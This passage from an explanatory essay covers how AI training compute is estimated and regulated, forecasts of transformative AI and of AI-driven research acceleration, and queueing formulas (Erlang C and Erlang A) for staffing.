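Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study with small models and the 2020 way of counting, and got an exponent close to the 2020 one. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues retrained models instead, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They also found that leaving out compute mattered, in their case the compute used by the model's last layer, but they attributed the rest of the gap to training settings that suited some model sizes better than others. The counting choice therefore explains a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

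### What outsiders can work out about a secret run

For the leading models of 2026, outsiders usually know neither the parameter count nor the chip-hours. In such cases, Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of test scores against compute, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's scores. This assumes that the unknown model's developer gets about as much ability out of each FLOP as the others do. If the developer is three times as efficient, the estimate is three times too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing only models of similar efficiency.

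Extrapolating from earlier models is no more reliable. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the trend of earlier GPT releases would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, but Epoch estimates that it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they might be, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the least certain grade. According to leaked figures in the Transformer article, OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip and a utilization of 30–50%, that gives between 1.7 and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guess about utilization hardly matters, since the whole range lies between the two main legal thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The accuracy of the leak matters far more, because if an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ could be wrong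 by a factor of 31, the true figure could be above or below either threshold.

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026 he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point on social media and added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

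One of the replies there, from Vladimir Nesov, shows how an outside estimate goes wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters per token and were trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters. D is then 120N, so the formula gives 6 × 120 × N², or 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the estimate, and the 31% reduction in N roughly halves it again because N is squared. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from the profit margin Anthropic would make on serving it, which depends on a further guess about utilization.

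Nesov chose the inputs for the revised guess to match Anthropic's statement, and other combinations would match it equally well. The statement covers only "most" of Anthropic's models, so the largest ones may have used more compute than it indicates. Nesov expects that the Fable and Mythos models exceeded 10²⁶.

Anthropic had corrected an outsider in the same direction before. In March 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). These figures are consistent with the cost formula from the first section. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $225 million, while $30 million would buy about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

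### Compute thresholds in law

An error of this size can determine whether a law appears to cover a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk" and requires its developer to notify the Commission within two weeks, as Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. Nesov's first guess would have put the Opus 4 models above the two states' threshold and the second puts them below it, but both put them above the EU's.

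The law relies on developers' estimates of their own compute rather than outsiders' guesses. The European Commission lets developers use either formula, or any other method, as long as they document their assumptions and their best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer who in good faith reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, may therefore have used as much as 1.29 × 10²⁵. Epoch's original layer-by-layer figure for the transformer would have fallen outside that margin, because the correction raised it by 34%.

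Before estimating a model's training compute, a developer has to know which compute to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Compute spent on | In 6ND for the final run? | In the Commission's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the model on its training tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing tokens with one another (attention) | No | Yes |
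| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | No | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | No |
| Training a larger model to act as teacher | No | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | No |

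The exception for repeated calculations matters to anyone who measures compute with chip counters. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. This can add as much as 2ND, which the counters include and the developer may subtract. The exception for teacher models has larger consequences, because a company can train a very large model, use it to teach a small one, and leave the large model's training out of the small one's total. If the large model generates private training data for the small one, the compute used to generate that data does count.

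Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI implies that the exception for experiments excludes most of what a company spends on computing. The legal total is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a company needs to produce a model, though the law uses it for a different purpose.

Compute thresholds are meant to pick out models for closer inspection. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them as a first filter. It argues that crossing a threshold should lead to notification, evaluations and risk assessments, and that the results should inform which safeguards are appropriate. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

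For a compute threshold, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because later evaluations can clear the harmless model but may never be run on the dangerous one. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP fails in this way, since models that advanced the frontier fell below it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, and Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Epoch assumed in its 2025 update on run lengths, a tenfold cut makes up for about two years of progress. It would also cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected more than a hundred above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

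A further objection is that a single total doesn't show how much of the compute went into reinforcement learning, and moving the line doesn't fix this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Later training evidently made much of the difference. Anthropic hasn't said how much compute that training took, so we can't tell from these scores whether the three models' totals would have reflected the difference. If the later training took little compute, the totals would have been nearly the same.

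European regulators can work around both problems. The Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on other technical criteria. It could also ask developers for separate compute figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which those who follow the guidelines already have to estimate to calculate the total.

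## Estimates of the compute needed to build and run human-level AI

Forecasters have also estimated the compute needed to train a future model that could do most of the work people do. They mainly use two formulas. One gives the year when a developer could afford to train such a model, and the other gives how many human workers a company's chips could stand in for.

The first formula multiplies three quantities for each year t: the money S that a developer would spend on a training run, the FLOP F that a dollar buys, and the algorithmic progress A since a starting year. S times F is the actual compute. Multiplying it by A gives "effective compute", which is what the same result would have cost with the old methods. The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the required amount R:

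$$S_t\,F_t\,A_t \ge R$$

If effective compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of G every year, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log G}$$

An error in G therefore changes the wait much more than an error of the same proportion in R. If R is 10¹² times C₀ and G is 3.6, the wait is 21.6 years. Making R ten times larger adds only 1.8 years, whereas raising G to 10.7 with R unchanged shortens the wait to 11.7 years.

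### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra had no direct evidence about R, so she took several guesses from biology and averaged them, weighted by plausibility. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the model had to learn, from seconds to years. The most extreme used all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Her median date for TAI was in the early 2050s.

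The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. These are the yearly growth factors, with the forecasters' figure for actual compute calculated from the other two.

| Input | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Actual compute in the largest runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
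| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The forecasters' largest error was in algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which they had left out. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. That compute fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months, so efficiency rose by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow task would overstate progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a slower rate. In the example above, using 1.7 instead of 1.3 would have cut the wait from 21.6 years to 18, so most of the error came from the study she started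 with rather than her adjustment. Alexander explains that researchers had already found the easy improvements for a task like matching AlexNet, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

Critics mostly attacked the anchors instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted them and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. But according to Alexander, keeping only the most plausible brain anchor barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem by arguing that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two parameters, such as algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for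 important rates. Cotra's own sensitivity analysis gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but their agreement doesn't validate it. The look-back tested only the model's inputs, and the date itself can't be tested until human-level AI arrives.

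### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that replaced the brain with a measurement of language models. Its Direct Approach asks how much compute it would take to train a model whose scientific writing a human judge couldn't tell from a scientist's. It uses the loss equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in the Chinchilla study:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

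L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited parameters (N) and limited training tokens (D). A is a constant here, not algorithmic progress. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Epoch's page prints A as 306, apparently by mistake.

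The excess loss, L − E, is also the average evidence per token that a perfect judge gets about whether a human or the model wrote a text. To go from even odds to 90% certainty, the judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, which takes 2.2/(L − E) tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the excess loss is 0.083 + 0.163, or about 0.247, so the judge needs about 9 tokens. People need more text than a perfect judge, so Epoch multiplied the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53, which gives about 470 tokens.

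Epoch set the threshold between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, 45 times Chinchilla's figure, so the excess loss has to fall to one forty-fifth of Chinchilla's. With the best balance of N and D, excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. The model would therefore need about 5 × 10¹⁰ times Chinchilla's compute, or 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

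Epoch treated such figures as an upper bound, because an AI could do useful science without imitating scientists perfectly. It therefore moved the whole distribution two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude. Under its assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, it estimated a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029.

R is a much weaker input here than in Cotra's forecast. Epoch took the slowdown factor from a poll of its own staff, whose answers implied a 15th percentile of 9.8 and an 85th of 290. Because a small change in loss takes a large change in compute, that 29-fold range becomes nearly ten orders of magnitude in R, or about seven after Epoch's adjustment. Effective compute would take about seven years to grow by seven orders of magnitude if it grew 10.7-fold a year, and over twelve if it grew 3.6-fold.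 Epoch proposed measuring how quickly people can spot a model's writing, but the published forecast used the poll.

Epoch also repeated Cotra's approach to algorithmic progress. It started with the rate of improvement in computer vision, 2.5 times a year, and adjusted it using another staff poll on how well that rate would carry over. The poll's median multiplier was about two-thirds, which lowers the rate to 1.8 times a year.

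### How fast algorithms improve

Nearly all later estimates are higher, but they vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including those by Anson Ho, Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill. The table adds two from December 2025, one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues) and one in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

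| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Assumption about transformative AI | 1.3 times |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Gundlach and others, 2025 | Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and others, 2025 | Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5 times |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | All of training | 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Most capable models of their time | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
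| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10 times |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Matching a level that others have reached | 16 to 60 times |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Estimates limited to pre-training miss the gains from reinforcement learning and other later training. MIRI's figure tracks the least compute any model has used so far to reach each level of ability. A developer catching up by copying known methods can reduce that compute faster than a leading developer who has to invent them. Epoch AI adds that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name, because some of the saving comes from better data.

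The December 2025 study by Ho and colleagues shows why even a single method leaves such a wide range. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models, then assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training compute:

$$\text{score} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + b$$

Here k is what extra compute adds and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of

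$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

A modest change in k has a large effect because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family gave a k of 0.20 and a gain of about 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and about 20x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. In the example with 12 orders of magnitude, if actual compute grows 3.6x a year, the wait is 9 years at their central estimate, 5 at the top of their range and almost 22 at the bottom.

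More seriously, the formula treats algorithms and compute as independent. Gundlach's results suggest that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. If so, some of the measured progress depends on growing compute and would fade if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability depends on compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. Once algorithmic quality exceeds compute, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. A forecaster who multiplies the two trends together would miss this dependence, even with accurate measurements of each.

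### Counting digital workers

The second formula divides the compute available for running AI by the compute that one AI worker uses. Epoch AI applied it to OpenAI and GPT-5 in 2025, measuring both amounts in tokens. Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in two ways.

- From hardware: OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 2 FLOP per parameter, GPT-5 probably used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. That makes roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
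- From usage: 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each make 16 trillion tokens, and software developers' use adds perhaps another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion. To convert tokens into workers, Epoch used tests by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour workday is then worth 0.8 to 8 million tokens:

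$$\frac{19 \text{ trillion}}{8 \text{ million}} \approx 2.4 \text{ million} \qquad \frac{19 \text{ trillion}}{0.8 \text{ million}} \approx 24 \text{ million}$$

Another conversion uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. That is 240,000 tokens in a workday, which implies 80 million workers. Epoch combined both conversions and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The midpoint of the METR range on a logarithmic scale is 7.6 million, close to Epoch's median, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have had little effect on the median.

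Older estimates divided compute by the brain's supposed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gives about 116,000 workers. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, which is in fact only 60 times as large. Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from mismatched units, because the brain calculation assumes workers who never stop. With eight-hour days, it would give about 350,000.

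Counting "workers" leaves out several things, including reliability. If GPT-5 succeeds on half its attempts and someone notices every failure, retries halve the number of workers. Unnoticed failures are worse, so someone has to check the output. Spending ten minutes a day checking each of 7 million digital workers would take about 233,000 reviewers, if each could do five hours of concentrated review a day, while the leading AI companies together employed around 10,000 people.

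The count also covers only tasks that the model can do. GPT-5 couldn't do some tasks however many tokens it used, and those may delay the rest. If AI does 80% of the hours in a project and people must do the other 20%, the project can't go more than five times as fast, even with unlimited digital workers. The chips were also already in use, since most of those 19 trillion tokens were answers to ChatGPT's users.

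How much this matters depends on the question. Epoch considers 7 million workers too few to transform the world economy, even if they could do every human task. But even the bottom of its interval, 400,000, is 40 times the staff of the leading AI companies, so a better token count would not change whether AI researchers could outnumber human ones. Whether they would speed up research depends on the compute they need for experiments, which the formula leaves out.

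### When researchers also need experiments

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers who expected compute for experiments to become a bottleneck. They also thought that abundant AI labour could design better experiments and learn more from each one, and that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute in AI research more easily than it can replace other inputs in other industries.

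Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They described research effort with a constant-elasticity production function, a standard tool in economics:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

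To see what σ does, give both inputs equal weight, start each at 1, and multiply labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same.

| σ | Growth in research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could improve its own algorithms at an explosive rate without more chips. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off, which they think is implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is much weaker and might hold. The dividing line in their theory is σ = 1, but it is less sharp for a planner, because at σ = 0.89 the ceiling is so high that research could speed up enormously before reaching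 it.

They estimated σ from companies' choices. If companies minimise costs,

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \sigma \ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The last term is constant, so σ is the slope of a line through the data. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts included staff who did no research, and many wages came from job advertisements. They had no yearly data on research compute at all. They took training compute from Epoch's list of models and divided it by three for every company and year, because of one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

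The first version gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. But as models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This adds a term for training compute to the equation, and σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

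The two versions interpret the same history differently. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it. In one version, this suggests that they were replacing labour with compute. The other version is based on the cost of each large experiment, which rose as models grew. In that version, companies spent more on experiments because they couldn't do without them.

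Whitfill and Wu argue for the second version by noting that adding training compute shouldn't have changed the slope if the first version were right. Their data can't support that test, because they set research compute at a third of training compute. The added variable is therefore already part of K, on the left-hand side of the equation, and adding it would change the slope even if the first version were correct. The fixed ratio also makes the number of large experiments the same in every year, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

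The first estimate isn't robust either. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. Using local wages to correct for other influences on companies' choices gave 2.77 for the first version and 0.13 for the second.

### The missing compute

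When Whitfill and Wu posted the study online, a reader pointed out that their method put OpenAI's research compute at about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost around $30 million. OpenAI had spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Wu and Whitfill replied that even an error of this size need not affect σ. Suppose the true research compute is qK, where K is the measured amount and q is unknown. The equation becomes

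$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \ln q + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

If q is always 30, it shifts the line down without changing its slope. If q varies but is independent of the ratio of wages to compute prices, it adds noise but does not bias the slope.

The reply is correct, but its condition is hard to meet. Omitted-variable bias occurs when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with a variable in the regression. If δ is the slope of ln q on ln(w/r), the regression estimates σ − δ instead of σ. Compute became cheaper relative to wages over the decade, so anything else with a trend over those years will be correlated with w/r. It would be surprising if q had no trend while AI companies grew from small laboratories into huge businesses.

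With an estimate of 2.58, the formula puts the true σ below 1 only if δ is below −1.58. That would require measured compute to have been far less complete in the early years, with q falling more than 38-fold for every tenfold rise in w/r. If unrecorded experiments grew faster than recorded training, δ is positive and the true σ is even higher than 2.58. The first version's conclusion therefore holds under a fair amount of bias from q, although the other checks still count against it. The problem is more serious for the second version, because measured research compute is always a third of training compute. All the real variation in the number of large experiments is therefore in q, and the regression omits the input it is meant to study.

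Wu and Whitfill agreed that the objection should make people less certain of their estimates. Both also worked on the 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. The review suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later model of AI research, leaves out the experimental bottleneck.

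Cunningham and colleagues also offer a way around σ, which is to measure directly how much each improvement in AI adds to research. They use Epoch's index of AI capabilities, on which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. Let a be the yearly gain from algorithms and u the proportional rise in research effort per index point. If research effort grows threefold a year, AI progress becomes self-sustaining when

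$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln 3} \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

With a set at 3, u has to exceed about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% needed.

That conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. With u at 9%, the threshold is about sevenfold a year. Ho and colleagues' December 2025 estimate of sixfold falls just short, while Ho's 2026 estimate of tenfold exceeds it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the threshold would be about 50-fold a year. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than threefold,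 which would raise the threshold further.

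## How many people a queue needs, from call centres to robotaxis

Suppose a team gets 100 requests an hour and each takes 6 minutes on average. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, exactly what ten people can do, so staffing to the average gives a team of ten and a load of 1. If requests arrive at random, the queue then grows without limit, as it would for the 120 reviewers in the first section. On average, about 30 requests would be waiting after eight hours and about 60 after 32 hours.

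### The Erlang C formula

The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request has to wait when n people share one queue. Let R be the number of people the work would keep busy on average, here 100 requests an hour times 0.1 hours, or 10. Then

$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{\dfrac{R^n}{n!}\cdot\dfrac{n}{n-R}}{\displaystyle\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\frac{R^m}{m!} + \dfrac{R^n}{n!}\cdot\dfrac{n}{n-R}}$$

Each term in the sum is the relative likelihood that exactly m people are busy and no requests are waiting. The numerator covers every situation in which all n people are busy. The relative likelihood that all n are busy with no queue is Rⁿ/n!, and each request added to the queue multiplies this by R/n. These likelihoods add up to Rⁿ/n! times n/(n − R), which is infinite when n equals R. The average wait, counting requests that don't wait at all, is P(wait) times the average task length divided by n − R.

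| People | Load | Chance of waiting | Average wait | P99 wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.91 | 68% | 4.1 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 12 | 0.83 | 45% | 81 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 14 | 0.71 | 17% | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

Adding a twelfth person cuts the average wait by two-thirds. Whether 12 is enough depends on how much harm a long wait does. A shop might accept one customer in a hundred waiting more than 11 minutes, but an ambulance service couldn't.

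### The square-root rule

How much spare staff a team needs depends on how far the work strays from its average. When requests arrive independently and nobody has to wait, the number in progress has a standard deviation of √R. Spare staff should therefore grow with √R rather than with R:

$$n = R + \beta\sqrt{R}$$

Here β sets the quality of service. According to *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2005), the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang described this rule in 1924 and reported that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used it since 1913.

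In the example, 14 people corresponds to a β of about 1.26. With 100 times as much work (R = 1,000), the same β gives 1,040 people, and the chance of waiting is slightly lower, at 14%. The spare staff fall from 40% of the work to 4%. Sharing a queue reduces the number of staff needed for the same reason. Ten separate teams of 14 need 140 people in total, while a single team doing all their work needs about 113.

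A fixed ratio of staff to customers therefore can't be right at every size. In an example from Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, a call centre needs 10 agents for 100 calls an hour but only 83 for 1,200, where a fixed ratio would give 120. But a larger team's efficiency leaves it proportionally less room for extra demand. A 5% rise in requests would overload the team of 1,040, while the team of 14 could take a rise of almost 40% before its backlog grew without limit.

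### Uneven task lengths

Erlang C assumes that task lengths follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Real task lengths may vary more or less than that, and the variability factor corrects for the difference.

Consider a request that arrives while the only person on duty is busy. It first has to wait for the rest of the current task. Long tasks take up more of the day than short ones, so the request is more likely to arrive during a long one. If s is the average task length and c is the standard deviation divided by the mean, the average time left is

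$$s\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}$$

With one person, the average wait is exactly the Erlang C wait multiplied by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of task times divided by their mean. With several people, the same formula is a common approximation. If every task takes the same time, c is 0 and the formula gives half the Erlang C wait.

If 90% of tasks instead take 2 minutes and 10% take 42, the average is still 6 minutes, so the load doesn't change. But c² is 4, so the factor is 2.5 and the average wait with 12 people rises from 81 seconds to about 3.4 minutes. A planner who records only the average task length would miss this increase.

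### Testing Erlang C

Besides exponential task lengths, Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a known average rate, that everyone on the team is equally fast and always available, and that nobody gives up waiting. Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison (2010), in *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, compared the formula with a discrete-event simulation that relaxed many of these assumptions. They found significant errors, most of them pessimistic, meaning the simulated call centre did better than the formula predicted.

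In a related working paper, *Evaluating the Erlang C and Erlang A Models for Call Center Modeling*, Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison simulated 1,000 combinations of conditions, with 10 to 100 agents and loads from 0.65 to 0.95. On average, Erlang C predicted that 17.9% of callers would wait, but only 9.9% did in the simulation, an error of 8 percentage points. The worst error was 49 points. The formula was too pessimistic in 72% of the combinations. It did worse on the length of the wait, predicting an average of 37 seconds when the simulated average was 3.

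Erlang C overstates the chance of waiting mainly because impatient callers hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone behind them. Only 2.4% of simulated callers hung up on average, but where 2% to 5% did, the formula overstated the chance of waiting by 12 percentage points. Its errors were smallest in large call centres with low loads. Even with 100 agents, the error was still about 30 points at a load of 0.95.

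Variation in call lengths had no significant effect on the error in the estimated chance of waiting. This doesn't refute the variability factor, which concerns how long people wait. The simulations also covered only values of c from 0.75 to 1.25, a range over which the factor rises from 0.78 to 1.28. The exponential assumption did little harm in the Rotterdam call centre, too.

Uncertainty about the number of calls pushed Erlang C's errors the other way, towards optimism. If the team of 12 gets 110 requests an hour on half of days and 90 on the other half, the forecast of 100 is right on average, but the average wait is 4.2 minutes on busy days and 32 seconds on quiet ones. That averages 2.3 minutes, compared with the 81 seconds calculated for a steady 100. In the simulations where Erlang C was too optimistic, the actual number of calls typically differed from the forecast by about 15%.

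Real forecasts can be less accurate than any in the simulations. Robbins and colleagues cite an earlier study of 11 call-centre projects, in which forecasts missed the actual number of calls by an average of more than 10% in eight projects and more than 25% in four. The simulations assumed forecast errors with a standard deviation of at most 20%, which corresponds to an average error of about 16%. The finding that Erlang C is usually too cautious may not hold for the four projects with the largest errors.

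### Erlang A: callers who hang up

Erlang A adds one input, the average time a caller will wait before hanging up. A longer queue loses callers faster, which limits its length, so the original team of ten can now cope, though some callers give up. Suppose that callers' patience averages 6 minutes, the same as the length of a call. Everyone in the system then leaves at the same rate, whether they are waiting or being served, so the number present follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. With ten agents, 54% of callers have to wait, the average wait is 45 seconds and 12.5% hang up.

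Staffing to the average load does much less harm in a large call centre. In Mandelbaum and Zeltyn's example, 6,000 calls an hour at 4 minutes each are enough work for 400 agents. Under Erlang C, 400 agents would face an endless backlog. But if callers are willing to wait 4 minutes on average before hanging up, about half get an answer immediately, the average wait is 5 seconds and only 2% hang up. This explains why some managers who staff to the average get decent results.

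The timing of hang-ups matters as much as their number. With 50 agents and 48 one-minute calls a minute, Erlang C gives an average wait of 20.8 seconds. If callers have an average patience of 2 minutes, the wait falls to 3.7 seconds and 3.1% of callers hang up. Removing 3.1% of calls at random would only reduce the wait from 20.8 to 8.8 seconds. Hang-ups reduce it further because they happen when the queue is long, which is when losing a caller shortens the wait most.

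Mandelbaum and Zeltyn compared Erlang A with a year of hourly records from an Israeli bank. The formula slightly overestimated waits and hang-ups in busy hours, and it predicted the chance of waiting very well except when the lines were very quiet or very busy. They used each hour's actual calls and staffing and estimated patience from the same year's records, so the good fit is partly due to calibration on the data being predicted. A large American bank still found Erlang A good enough to use instead of a simulation when planning the work of its 10,000 telephone agents.

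Callers' patience can change, though. Among the Israeli bank's customers who needed help with its website and had to wait, 38% hung up whether the average delay was 100 seconds or 240. Erlang A would have predicted 2.4 times as many at the longer delay. These callers seem to have learned when to expect a long wait.

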